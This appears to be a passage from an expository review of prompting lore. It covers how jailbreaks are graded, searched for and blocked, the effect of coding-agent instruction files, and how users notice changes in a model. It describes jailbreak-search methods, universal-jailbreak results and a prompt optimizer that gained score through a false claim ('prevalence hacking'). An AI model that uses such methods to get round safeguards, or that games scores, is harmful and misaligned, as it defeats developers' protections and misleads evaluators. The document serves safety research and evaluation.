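To compare graders, five people rated 1,361 replies to 60 of the questions. The replies came from four models and 17 jailbreak methods, including some from JailbreakChat. In the table, the average error is the grader's score minus the human score. The last column shows how well the grader's ranking of the methods on GPT-3.5 matched the human ranking, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse.

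| Grader | Average error | Match with human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.48 | −0.39 |
| Model asked whether the reply refused | +0.35 | −0.29 |
| Model asked how harmful the reply was (GPT-4 Judge) | +0.21 | 0.16 |
| Classifier trained for the purpose (HarmBench) | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT | +0.01 | 0.85 |

The two graders that checked only for refusals were of no use for choosing between methods. Their rankings were somewhat negatively correlated with the human ranking, although with only 17 methods that could be due to chance.

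Souly and colleagues suspected that templates were making the models less capable. With an ordinary model, a bad score may mean either that it refused or that it couldn't answer well. They therefore tried 37 methods on Dolphin, a model retrained not to refuse. Because Dolphin would answer without a jailbreak, any difference in quality had to come from the jailbreak. The methods that did most to stop other models refusing tended to produce worse answers from Dolphin. In a second experiment, they applied the methods to 171 harmless exam questions, and the same ones tended to lower GPT-4o's accuracy.

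Most of the 37 methods did poorly on the forbidden questions too, and only two averaged above 0.5 on GPT-4o. Choosing the best method separately for each question raised the average to 0.95. Part of that increase is selection noise, but trying many methods still helps an attacker, who needs only one good answer.

The finding about capability doesn't extend to every jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes jailbreaks by the institute's experts that produced answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. Forum templates can differ greatly in quality from attacks that specialists develop for one model.

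Scoring is still a problem. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) found that the choice of grader can still change a study's conclusions, and that StrongREJECT did well on both datasets in the paper. The StrongREJECT rubric also leans toward high scores; the version in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) instructs the grading model to choose the higher number when in doubt.

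### People and automated search

People did better in a recent test by the research nonprofit FAR.AI. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources. A program combined them at random 1,000 times, and experts guided another 500 combinations. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

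| Model | Random search (1,000 tries) | Expert guidance (500 tries) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Per try, the experts succeeded about 12 times as often as the program on Grok and 26 times as often on Gemini. They did better because they concentrated on a few effective building blocks, while the program also used some that did nothing or made success less likely. Both approaches did best on the same models and topics, so the experts didn't find a different kind of weakness.

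However, the program was a weak opponent because it drew combinations at random and, unlike a prompt optimizer, learned nothing from the results. Timm and colleagues deliberately left out methods that adapt to the target's replies. The UK AI Security Institute announced one such method in February 2026, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems.

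*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compares automated and manual attempts at the same security challenges. The automated attempts had a higher success rate on most of them. Programs generally did best on challenges that required systematic exploration, while people sometimes did better on those that required a new idea. Feedback probably explains much of the contrast with FAR.AI's result, because making many attempts helps a program far more if it can measure which ones are closer to succeeding. The users who wrote programs may also have been more skilled than those who typed by hand.

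Human and automated attacks are hard to compare fairly. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) points out that programs often make orders of magnitude more attempts than people, and that open competitions attract many beginners, who lower the human average. People and programs also find different attacks. According to *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025), people often miss effective inputs that look unnatural, while automated searches fail to find some human-invented strategies that work on many models.

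Knowing the defense also helps. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes automated searches with access to the model's chain of thought and the company's internal safeguard policies, which outsiders can't see. One part of this work took about 200,000 GPU-hours. The searches found new jailbreaks, and OpenAI added protections against them. Four outside companies, which combined human experts with automated tools, found none that met OpenAI's criteria. They had less information, but they may also have faced a stricter definition of success or a system OpenAI had already repaired.

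### How templates age

Sharing a template helps the developer to block it. For this reason, some Discord users asked others not to repost their templates on public sites. After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, 39 of the 55 templates that Shen and colleagues had tested succeeded less than 10% of the time. Lightly reworded versions of the most effective ones often worked again, so the update seems to have blocked familiar wording more than it fixed the underlying weakness. Timm and colleagues expected exact copies of public prompts to do badly, and reused only the ideas behind them.

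Jailbreak templates work only some of the time, on some questions, and their wording can stop working after an update that the developer never announces. The lore was most mistaken about these templates, which people shared as if they would work every time.

Finding a replacement can take much more work on newer models. The UK AI Security Institute compared two leading systems released six months apart and measured how long an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak for questions about biological misuse. The older system took 10 minutes, and the expert used a weakness that was already public. The newer one took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and the expert had to invent a new attack. The comparison covers only two systems, in one of the most heavily defended areas.

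The time needed to develop a universal jailbreak has not kept growing at that rate in every case. In spring 2026, the institute needed six hours to develop one for cyberattack requests on GPT-5.5, The Decoder reported. It later found such jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch of GPT-5.6, some of them within hours, according to the security vendor Penligent's account of OpenAI's system card. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. FAR.AI's failure to break GPT-5.6 Sol is therefore stronger evidence about the attacks it tried than about the model's security.

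OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of a fixed set of jailbreaks for high-risk biological requests, and its next model, GPT-6 Astra, refused 97.3%. Both were tested without the extra filters that protect the public versions. Attacker models had written these prompts to beat earlier GPT models, so the set makes the old models look unusually weak and can't include attacks designed for Astra. However, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker that it had not used in training, so Astra's robustness wasn't limited to examples it had trained on.

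Laboratories also pay people to look for new jailbreaks. Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026) describes a challenge that OpenAI opened in April 2026. OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that would get GPT-5.5 to answer all five of the challenge's biological safety questions, starting from a new chat and without triggering moderation. This is a much stricter test than a forum vote. Researchers with relevant experience could apply to take part. The challenge covered only one OpenAI product, so it couldn't show how well the same prompt would work elsewhere.

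### Uneven protection

The people who shared templates were right that a model may refuse a request in one context and answer it in another. Developers teach refusals with a limited range of examples, while a model learns language from a far wider range of text, so it can understand a request in an unfamiliar form without treating it as one to refuse. An expert role can also change how often a model refuses the same request.

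Protection also varies by topic. Davies (2025) reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that breaking safeguards took 5 hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content. Training explains only part of this difference, because some companies also add separate monitoring that covers only certain subjects. Progress in one area may not carry over to others. Timm and colleagues' experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biological requests on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in the other four areas they found at least as many as before.

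A more capable model isn't necessarily better protected. In data from a public competition, the UK AI Security Institute found that scores on a hard science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. The institute attributes the differences mainly to how much work each company puts into its defenses. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI estimated that finding a universal jailbreak by random search would cost $58 for the weakest of four models and probably more than $14,000 for the two strongest, if the method works on them at all.

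## System prompts and instruction files for coding agents

Rules for coding agents tend to stay in place after the reason for them has gone, whereas jailbreak templates stop working because developers act against them.

A coding agent is a language model with tools for reading files, editing them and running commands. It often starts a task without any information about the project's history, so developers write an instruction file, a text file that the agent reads as standing instructions. The file covers what a new colleague would learn from code reviews, such as which tests to run and which style to follow. The common names are AGENTS.md, an open format that many agents support, and CLAUDE.md, which Anthropic's Claude Code reads. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) gives estimates of how many projects have an instruction file, ranging from 5% of mature projects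 to 21.7% of projects that use agents.

The company that makes the agent also writes a system prompt. The agent sends both texts with every request, so each sentence has to work for tasks its author never saw.

### Capital letters and a rule for every failure

A post on DEV Community, a site where programmers publish advice, lists habits that teams developed for Claude 3.5. The teams wrote "CRITICAL", "MUST" and "NEVER" in capitals, repeated a rule in three wordings, and made rules absolute, such as requiring the search tool for every question. The post describes these habits as a rational response to a model that sometimes ignored subtler instructions, but reports no test.

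Developers also add rules when something goes wrong. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) is one developer's record of 118 agent failures, nearly all from a six-week period, and of the safeguards added each week. Some fixes, including a background program installed to stop agents from editing out-of-date copies of files, caused new failures.

Developers can easily believe that a new rule has worked when it has had no effect. Suppose an agent makes a certain mistake in one session out of ten, and the developer adds a rule against it. Even if the rule does nothing, there is a 90% chance that the next session will be free of the mistake, and a 35% chance that the next ten sessions will all be. To show reliably that a rule had halved the mistake's frequency, the developer would need more than 400 sessions with the rule and as many without it.

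### Do instruction files help agents finish tasks?

The largest of the controlled tests found no clear benefit from instruction files. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) took 138 tasks from 12 Python projects whose developers had written such files. Four agents tried each task with no file, with the developers' file, and with a file that the agent's own model had written using the recommended command or prompt. A task counted as solved if the agent's code passed a set of tests.

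| | No file | Model-written | Developer-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in tasks solved (points) | – | −2.0 | +2.4 |
| Cost per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $1.15 | $1.33 | $1.30 |
| Cost per task, GPT-5.2 | $0.38 | $0.57 | $0.54 |
| Cost per task, GPT-5.1 mini | $0.18 | $0.20 | $0.19 |
| Cost per task, Qwen3 30B | $0.13 | $0.15 | $0.15 |

Either change in the number of tasks solved could easily be due to chance. The developers' files did better than the model-written ones, but the difference was only just statistically significant and was one of four comparisons. Costs rose more clearly, by an average of 23% with model-written files and 19% with the developers' own. On another 300 tasks, from popular projects without instruction files, model-written files lowered the success rate by half a percentage point and raised costs by 20%.

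The files did change the agents' behavior. The agents used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which explains much of the extra cost.

Agents with an instruction file took about as many steps to reach the code that needed changing as agents without one, even though many files contain a project overview meant to help the agent find its way around. GPT-5.1 mini took more steps with a file. It spent some of them searching for the file and reading it, sometimes repeatedly, although the text was already in its prompt.

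Instruction files may still be useful despite these results, because the score counted only whether the code passed the tests. An agent could follow a rule about naming or documentation perfectly without raising that score. Gloaguen and colleagues also had a model rewrite the task descriptions to be detailed and precise, which may have supplied information that an instruction file would normally add.

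A smaller test on newer models produced a similar result. In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) ran Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 on tasks from three projects, with three runs per task. In a third condition, the agent could consult a set of wiki pages.

| Share of runs that passed | Claude Code (15 tasks) | Codex (17 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| No file | 53.3% | 58.8% |
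| Instruction file in every prompt | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Wiki pages to open when needed | 55.6% | 52.9% |

The scores alone prove little because there were so few tasks. Khatri calculates that 17 tasks would reveal even a 30-point effect only 57% of the time. The failures are more informative. In one, the agent built the whole feature but introduced a bug, and in another it chose the wrong approach to renewing a login. In both cases the agent lacked skill, and no fact in the instruction file would have helped.

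One file, which warned that the project's full set of tests took more than 20 minutes, did seem to save time. Claude Code ran the full set 3.7 times per attempt without the file and 2.4 times with it, and the average attempt got about ten minutes shorter. This comes from only five tasks, Khatri noticed it after the fact, and Codex showed no such effect. But such a warning is worth writing down, because otherwise an agent can learn how long the tests take only by running them.

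Khatri also cites an earlier study by Lulla and colleagues in which instruction files made agents faster, whereas Gloaguen and colleagues found that they raised costs. Both could be right, since a file may reduce an agent's work or add to it.

### Following one rule, and following many

*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) measured how often Claude Code followed a convention set in its instruction file, using 1,650 sessions. The file told the agent to begin every function it wrote or changed with the comment "@tracked". Without the file, the comment appeared in none of 1,669 functions. With it, Sonnet 4.6 included the comment in about two thirds of the functions it wrote or changed.

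McMillan then tested some of the lore about laying out a file. The agent followed the rule 60% of the time with a 25-line file and 64% with a 500-line one, although one popular guide advises keeping CLAUDE.md under about 300 lines. It also made no significant difference whether the rule was at the top or the bottom of the file, or whether a second file told the agent not to put such comments inside functions.

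The task mattered much more. Sonnet 4.6 followed the rule 84% of the time when building a button and 45% when reworking an existing sidebar. It also tended to follow the rule less often as a session went on. On average, each additional function lowered the odds of compliance by 5.6%. At that pace, a compliance rate of 70% would fall to 57% after ten more functions. The decline was uneven, and one of the three longer tasks showed none overall. McMillan hadn't planned this analysis, so it needs repeating.

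Length didn't reduce compliance with that one simple rule, but most files contain many rules that apply at once. Gwern's formula for steps of reasoning also applies to rules. If a model follows each of 20 rules 98% of the time, about a third of its results would break at least one.

In practice, adding rules also makes each one less reliable. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models up to 12 program-checkable requirements at once. With eight requirements, models met each one about 41% of the time and all eight 5.7% of the time. The formula predicts less than 0.1% for all eight, so the successes must have been concentrated in certain prompts or models. Once there were seven requirements, even the strongest model met all of them less than half the time.

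Adding more rules reduces compliance with some rules far more than with others. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), Claude 3.5 kept its lines of code within a length limit 97% of the time when that was the only style rule, but 2% of the time when there were five others. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 99% to 20%. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) likewise suggests that with 7 to 15 requirements, compliance depends heavily on which requirements they are. With more than 15, compliance dropped for nearly all models.

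The problem may take longer to appear in stronger models. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes an experiment by Jaroslawicz and colleagues with 10 to 500 simple rules, each requiring a certain keyword. The best models' performance stayed steady up to a threshold and then fell sharply. A developer who adds one rule at a time to such a model might see no decline until the list was already long.

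There is some evidence that emphasis helps. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026), three models followed formatting rules less often when they also had another task to do, and an emphatic reminder brought compliance back to 90–100%. But the reminder also separated the rule from the rest of the prompt and repeated it at the end, so the emphasis itself may have contributed little. The reminder became unreliable when the prompt contained several rules.

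### The vendors change their advice

Anthropic and OpenAI now advise against much of this lore. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more strongly to the system prompt than earlier models, so wording meant to encourage tool use may now cause overuse. The guide recommends replacing "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when" with "Use this tool when". OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* reserves words such as "ALWAYS" and "NEVER" for rules with no exceptions, like safety rules and required output fields.

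Anthropic also recommends giving the reason for a rule. Instead of writing "NEVER use ellipses", a developer can explain that a text-to-speech program will read the answer aloud and can't pronounce them. The model can then apply the same reason to symbols the rule doesn't mention.

Even so, the same page includes a sample prompt that uses a capitalized "DO NOT" and "NEVER" to stop Claude from using too many bullet points. According to a note below it, Fable 5.1 already formats less than earlier models, so the sample can suppress structure that an answer needs.

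Anthropic has made the largest cuts, in Claude Code's own system prompt. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025) reports that the prompt shrank only from 188 lines to 169 when version 2.0 came out in September 2025, and suggests that some of the deleted lines were quick fixes the new model no longer needed. In July 2026, the Anthropic engineer Thariq Shihipar announced a much bigger cut. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed over 80% of the prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with "no measurable loss" on its coding evaluations.

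Shihipar gives the example of an old rule that Claude should write no comments by default and never more than one short line. The rule was wrong for some complicated code and for users who wanted more documentation, but Anthropic accepted this because earlier models often wrote incorrect comments. Under the new prompt, Claude should match the comments, naming and style of the surrounding code.

Conflicts between rules were another reason for the cut. Anthropic's staff found requests that contained both an instruction to leave documentation as appropriate and the instruction "DO NOT add comments". Claude could usually work out what the user wanted, but doing so took more reasoning.

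Cat Wu, who also works on Claude Code, gave another example in Willison's *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (2026). The prompt used to include an instruction to always verify changes to a user interface, which makes little sense if the user wants one word replaced quickly. Wu's team looked for instructions that were right 90% of the time and reworded them to allow for the other 10%. Only the newest models get the short prompt, because older ones still need the full version.

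"No measurable loss" suggests that the deleted text did little for Anthropic's coding scores, but a test of whether code works can miss changes in comments, tone or caution. Han and Kim showed how much can change in requirements that a score doesn't cover. Wu said the team was building tests for habits that annoy users, such as stopping after two of five parts to ask whether to continue, and admitted that it wasn't completely confident about the effect of a prompt change.

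OpenAI reports in *Using GPT-5.6* that leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% in a sample of internal coding-agent tests and cut costs by 33–67%. It doesn't describe the tests or say how it chose the sample, and it warns that results will vary. The savings are easier to believe than the higher scores, since a shorter prompt costs less to process every time.

The new advice isn't entirely consistent either. Shihipar lists giving examples among the practices that had become myths, because examples limit what the newest models try. *Prompting best practices*, which covers the same models, calls examples one of the most reliable ways to control format, tone and structure. Both can be right if examples help when the user wants a fixed form and hurt when the model has to find its own approach. But neither page gives test results for examples, so for now this advice is closer to lore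 than to a finding.

### How companies write their prompts

Most companies still write prompts by hand, often with a model's help. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Of 53 systems in use or on trial, 34% had entirely hand-written prompts, 45% had prompts that people drafted with a model's help, and 9% used a prompt optimizer. Only one of the 20 teams had explored automated optimization.

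The exact share is uncertain because nine percent of 53 is about five systems, and the survey reached people mainly through Berkeley events and professional networks. But a bias against optimizers is unlikely, since Matei Zaharia, who helped develop DSPy, and Lakshya Agrawal, who led the work on GEPA, both took part in the study.

Practitioners said they preferred methods that they could control and understand, and that allowed quick changes. Control is a good reason, because an optimizer can weaken a rule that its score doesn't measure, as happened to the escalation rule in Acharya and colleagues' experiment. Being able to read a prompt is a weaker reason, because an agent can break a clear rule a third of the time. Preferring quick changes also makes sense for teams using leading models, as most of the interviewed teams did, because optimizers have shown few clear gains on the strongest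 models.

Pan and colleagues speculate that optimizers also require extra engineering work. The lack of a score to optimize may be a bigger obstacle. Of the 20 teams, 15 had no set of test cases with expected answers and relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which compare two versions on real users. But missing test sets can't be the whole explanation, because five teams had built them and only one had tried an optimizer.

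Teams without test cases also have trouble judging their hand-written prompts. An A/B test can compare prompts, but only if the team has enough users and a result it can measure soon. Mistakes by an AI agent that handles insurance, for example, may show up only later as financial losses or delays for patients. One team kept old models running alongside new ones because an upgrade could break prompts that depended on the old model's behavior.

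### Why old rules stay

When an agent makes a mistake, the developer has an obvious reason to add a rule. Developers have no equally obvious reason to delete a rule that has become useless, because the agent works just as well with it as without it. Deleting it carries a small risk of bringing the old mistake back and has little visible benefit.

A model upgrade can make a rule harmful. Suppose a model searches too rarely, so the developer exaggerates and tells it to always search. If the model follows the rule only some of the time, it may search about as often as it should. A newer model that follows the rule more consistently will search even when it could answer correctly without searching.

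McMillan found that Sonnet 4.6 left out the required comment in about a third of functions and Opus 4.6 in 45%, so the DEV Community post's claim that Claude 4.6 reads a system prompt carefully and follows it is too simple. A model can overuse a tool and still miss a routine rule that applies to every function, so a developer can't assume that the same change will suit both kinds of rule.

Facts in an instruction file also go out of date when the project changes and nobody edits the file. The agent then has to choose between the file and the code. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) is about agents that follow the file and proposes a one-sentence fix.

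Old instruction files may matter more with the latest models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* warns that GPT-6 Astra can be more sensitive to instructions in files such as AGENTS.md, and that unclear or conflicting guidance may make the model stop work early. OpenAI strongly recommends checking these files. Anthropic has added a command to Claude Code that helps users shorten their instruction files, and advises them to leave out what the model can learn from the project's files and focus on the project's pitfalls.

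OpenAI's method for trimming a prompt is to remove one group of instructions at a time and rerun the same tests. This checks rules that most developers added without testing. But, as with any comparison of prompts, a small set of tests will probably miss a small loss in performance.

Even a large test set can miss rare disasters. Anthropic wrote some of its early rules to prevent worst cases such as deleted files. If an agent without such a rule would delete something important once in 1,000 tasks, a test of 200 tasks would have an 82% chance of missing the problem. Developers can guard against such failures outside the prompt, with permissions or a program that blocks dangerous commands. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, has a second model check commands before they run. Such checks have their own drawbacks, and *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* describes a false alarm that came back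 weeks later.

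## Whether people can predict, explain and notice what a model does

Developers keep old rules in their prompts partly because they can't tell what each rule does. To steer a model, people need to predict which prompt will work, explain why it worked, and notice when the model's behavior has changed. They may be able to do one of these without the others. For example, in December 2023 many users noticed, apparently correctly, that ChatGPT was leaving work unfinished, but some of them blamed the time of year.

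### Predicting which prompt will work

*Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (Zamfirescu-Pereira et al., 2023) studied how people without AI training write prompts. According to *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, non-experts in such research expected the model to behave like a person and tended to decide that it either could or couldn't do something. Models have since become much better at following ordinary language, but someone who decides after one badly worded request that a model can't do something will misjudge even a strong model.

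IBM staff weren't very systematic either. *Exploring Prompt Engineering Practices in the Enterprise* analyzes 1,523 edits they made to their prompts in 2023. In 22% of cases they changed several parts of the prompt at once, and about a fifth of edits came with a new setting, such as a different model. If the output then improved, the user couldn't know which change had helped. Users also undid or repeated earlier edits. This made up 11% of all edits, and 40% of edits to instructions about what the model should do when it doesn't know the answer. The researchers chose long sessions with many edits, so the sample leaves out prompts that worked at once.

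In *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong* (2024), 16 people asked an AI assistant for help with software. Some treated it like a search engine and typed keywords. Only two broke the task into steps, as official prompting guides recommend, and got the answers they wanted. Participants called the guidelines "not useful" because rewording the prompt was faster. Rewording is sensible for a single task, since users can see whether the instructions work, but it's a poor way to learn a rule that applies to later tasks.

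The twenty people in the Copilot interviews, mostly young and all recruited at a university, had more experience with chatbots. Nearly all had a strategy for writing prompts, but the strategies conflicted:

| Strategy | Belief behind it |
|---|---|
| Give as much description as possible | A detailed prompt gets a detailed answer |
| Be direct, or split the request into short prompts | Copilot misses details in long prompts |
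| Ask as if asking a person | Copilot responds like a person |

None of them mentioned using advice from the company that made the chatbot. One participant had looked up prompts several times and recommended telling ChatGPT to assume it was an expert before giving it a paper to read.

The interviews didn't test whether any strategy worked, but participants described two beliefs that would make a bad one hard to abandon. Many thought that Copilot would give the same answer if they repeated a question later, as long as its sources hadn't changed, so they would have no reason to run a prompt twice. Participants also often blamed their own wording for poor answers, and a user who always does this will never count a failure against the strategy.

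More users now expect the model to work out what they want. *How to Do Things with Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compared 1,000 English prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025, taken from ChatGPT conversations that users had made public. When people asked for a task, they named the action, such as "translate" or "summarize", in 62.9% of prompts in 2023 and 48.0% in 2025. More users wrote fragments like "to English" or pasted in text with no instruction. The share of requests with "please" or other polite wording fell from 16.2% to 10.9%.

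The share of first messages that named the action also fell, from 67.6% to 55.4%, so the change isn't only due to the 2025 sample containing more follow-up messages, which can rely on earlier ones. The drop is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But ChatGPT had many more users by 2025, so the difference may reflect new users as much as changed habits. Šekrst and Karlić also didn't examine whether the shorter prompts got good answers.

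A preliminary sample from r/ChatGPT, a forum where people trade prompting advice, showed the opposite pattern. Both groups could be acting sensibly, because a user in a chat can add missing details in the next message, while a prompt that runs unattended has to contain everything the model needs.

None of these studies measured prediction directly. A direct test would be to show people pairs of prompts, ask them which will score higher, and then run both prompts on several hundred questions. The closest evidence is that DSPy probably found a better prompt than Schulhoff did, but the program found it by trial and error, not by predicting what would work.

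### Explaining why a prompt works

A prompt may work for reasons that have little to do with its apparent meaning. In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2022) wrote more than 30 prompts for judging whether one sentence follows from another, then trained models on a small number of examples. The models learned as fast with many irrelevant or misleading prompts as with sensible ones.

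In *Prompt Waywardness*, Khashabi and colleagues (2022) studied continuous prompts, which are lists of numbers that a program adjusts directly instead of choosing words. People can try to read such a prompt by finding the words whose numbers in the model are closest to it. The researchers found continuous prompts that translated into descriptions of a different or even contradictory task and still performed within 2% of the best.

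In *Prompts have evil twins* (2024), Melamed and colleagues replaced ordinary prompts with strings of text that people can't understand but that led the model to behave similarly. Some of these strings also worked on other models.

Wording still affects what models do. Kojima's misleading sentences brought almost none of the benefit of "Let's think step by step", and a few true facts about honey and the Nile sharply lowered GPT-5 mini's math scores. The examples in Webson and Pavlick's experiments could have taught the models the task, whatever the prompt said. But people can't reliably infer a prompt's effect from its meaning.

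Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, found a similar problem with a more capable model. They tested whether written criticism works like a gradient, as TextGrad's name suggests. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet revise its own prompts for PhD-level science questions, arithmetic with invented operations, and logic puzzles about who is lying.

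In some runs, the researchers deliberately gave the optimizer wrong answers to learn from. On the science questions, for example, they marked the option after the right one as correct. If the criticism worked like a gradient, the wrong answers should have made the prompts much worse, but accuracy on new questions didn't fall significantly in any comparison.

How much this proves depends on the number of runs. When the optimizer adopted every new prompt without checking its score, Melcer and colleagues ran each condition 30 times, which gave a single comparison a 79% chance of detecting a large effect. When the optimizer tested each prompt before adopting it, they ran each condition only five times, which reduced the chance to 12%. The first set of runs is therefore fair evidence against a large effect, but the second is very weak evidence.

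Leaving out the answers altogether did lower accuracy on the logic puzzles in the unchecked runs. Melcer and colleagues' explanation is that the optimizer mostly learns general advice, such as to reason in steps or keep answers within the length limit, and rarely learns anything from a particular question. Even a wrong answer may be enough to produce such advice.

The search still helped. Having Claude reword the prompt without changing its meaning brought no significant gain, while prompts based on feedback often did better than those written without it. In a follow-up on the puzzles, testing five new prompts at each step gave significantly better results than adopting every prompt unchecked, but testing only one did not. The optimizer seems to have worked by selection rather than like a gradient, gaining mainly from more chances to find a good prompt.

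One of the best prompts for the logic puzzles contained a false claim. Each puzzle asks whether three people are telling the truth, and sometimes the right answer for one of them is "unknown". The prompt included the claim that the puzzles were "ALWAYS designed to have definitive answers" and an instruction that Claude should never accept "unknown" prematurely. Melcer and colleagues tested each of the prompt's eight sections alone, and then the whole prompt with one section removed at a time. Only the section with the false claim clearly affected accuracy.

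False advice can raise a model's score. Suppose that 10 of 100 puzzles have an "unknown" in the correct answer, and that the model wrongly answers "unknown" on 30 of the other 90. If banning "unknown" leads it to solve 20 of those 30, it gains 20 points and loses at most 10. Melcer and colleagues call this "prevalence hacking", because it exploits how rare one of the answers is. If enough of the puzzles were unsolvable, the same instruction would lower the score.

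The instruction came from a mistake by a second model call, which judged the answers in this run without seeing the answer key. It treated all three people in one puzzle as definitely telling the truth, although there was no way to know this about one of them, and the optimizer turned that mistake into a general rule. When the optimizer could see the right answers, it usually wrote more accurate advice, such as to try several approaches before concluding "unknown". Claude often followed that advice only partly, gave up early and scored lower.

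A developer who read the winning prompt might have concluded that it worked because the puzzles always had definite answers. Reading a prompt therefore does not prove why the model behaves as it does. Removing one section at a time and rerunning the test gives better evidence, but it shows only which section matters, not why.

Users of a commercial chatbot can't run that test, because they usually can't see or edit its system prompt. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) warns that users may blame the model for behavior that comes from these hidden instructions. In July 2025, the chatbot Grok began producing hate speech, and its maker, xAI, blamed unauthorized changes to the system prompt. That month, xAI deleted an instruction not to shy away from well-substantiated "politically incorrect" claims, then added a similar one three days later. Nobody could have told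 from Grok's replies alone whether they came from its training or its system prompt.

### Noticing that a model has changed

The winter-break theory held that ChatGPT had become lazy because it had learned to slow down in December. The observation that it had become lazy later gained some support. In January 2024, OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates* (2024) announced a new version of GPT-4 Turbo. CIO Dive quoted the company as saying that the update was meant to reduce "laziness", in which the model doesn't complete a task. OpenAI had released the first version of GPT-4 Turbo only the previous November, so users may simply have been noticing a new model.

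The explanation held up much less well. Ian Arawjo, who had failed to reproduce Rob Lynch's result, also objected to the statistics. According to DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?*, Arawjo argued that Lynch's t-test was invalid because answer lengths don't follow a bell curve, and found no significant difference with a more suitable test. The first objection isn't decisive, because with 477 answers for each month, the averages should follow a bell curve closely even if single answers don't, unless a few of them are extremely long.

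The failure to reproduce the result matters more, provided the second test was big enough. The difference Lynch found was about a third of the standard deviation of the answers, so a repeat would need about 140 answers for each month to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

Even a confirmed gap wouldn't have established the theory, because Lynch compared only two months on one coding task, and small changes to a prompt often change a model's answers. A stronger test would have used all twelve months and many tasks to see whether December stood out.

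Claude's users had better grounds for complaint in August and September 2025, when they reported worse and less consistent answers. Anthropic eventually found three bugs in the systems that run its models, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). The first affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from August 5 and became more common from August 29, according to Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025). A second bug affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and the smaller Haiku 3.5 from August 26.

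InfoQ reports that faults affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests at the peak. If the faults were random, a user who sent ten requests at that rate had an 83% chance of getting at least one bad answer. When the rate was 1%, the chance would have been under 10%. Two users could therefore have honestly disagreed about whether anything was wrong.

Willison, in *Anthropic*, quotes the company's explanation that its own evaluations missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. A user watching the model work will notice a mistake that it corrects along the way, but a test that scores only the final answer won't detect it. Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that had helped it isolate the bugs.

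Something similar happened in spring 2026 with Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a month of complaints to three changes:

| Dates | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| March 4 – April 7 | Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | Faster answers that seemed less intelligent |
| March 26 – April 10 | Bug in a feature that cleared old reasoning | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools |
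| April 16 – April 20 | Word limits added to the system prompt | Worse coding |

The second change is the best example of users describing a fault accurately. Anthropic had meant to clear Claude's old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour. A bug made the software clear it again on every later turn, so Claude worked without a record of why it had made its earlier decisions. Users who called Claude forgetful were almost literally right. The bug had passed code reviews and automated tests, and two unrelated changes at Anthropic made it hard to reproduce. Finding the cause took more than a week.

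Users probably couldn't have detected the third change by counting failures. It was an instruction that limited Claude to 25 words between tool uses and 100 words in most final answers. Anthropic had tested it for weeks without seeing any harm. Later, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt one by one and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. If that means three more failures in 100 tasks, a user who gave Claude 30 tasks in those four days would have seen about one extra failure.

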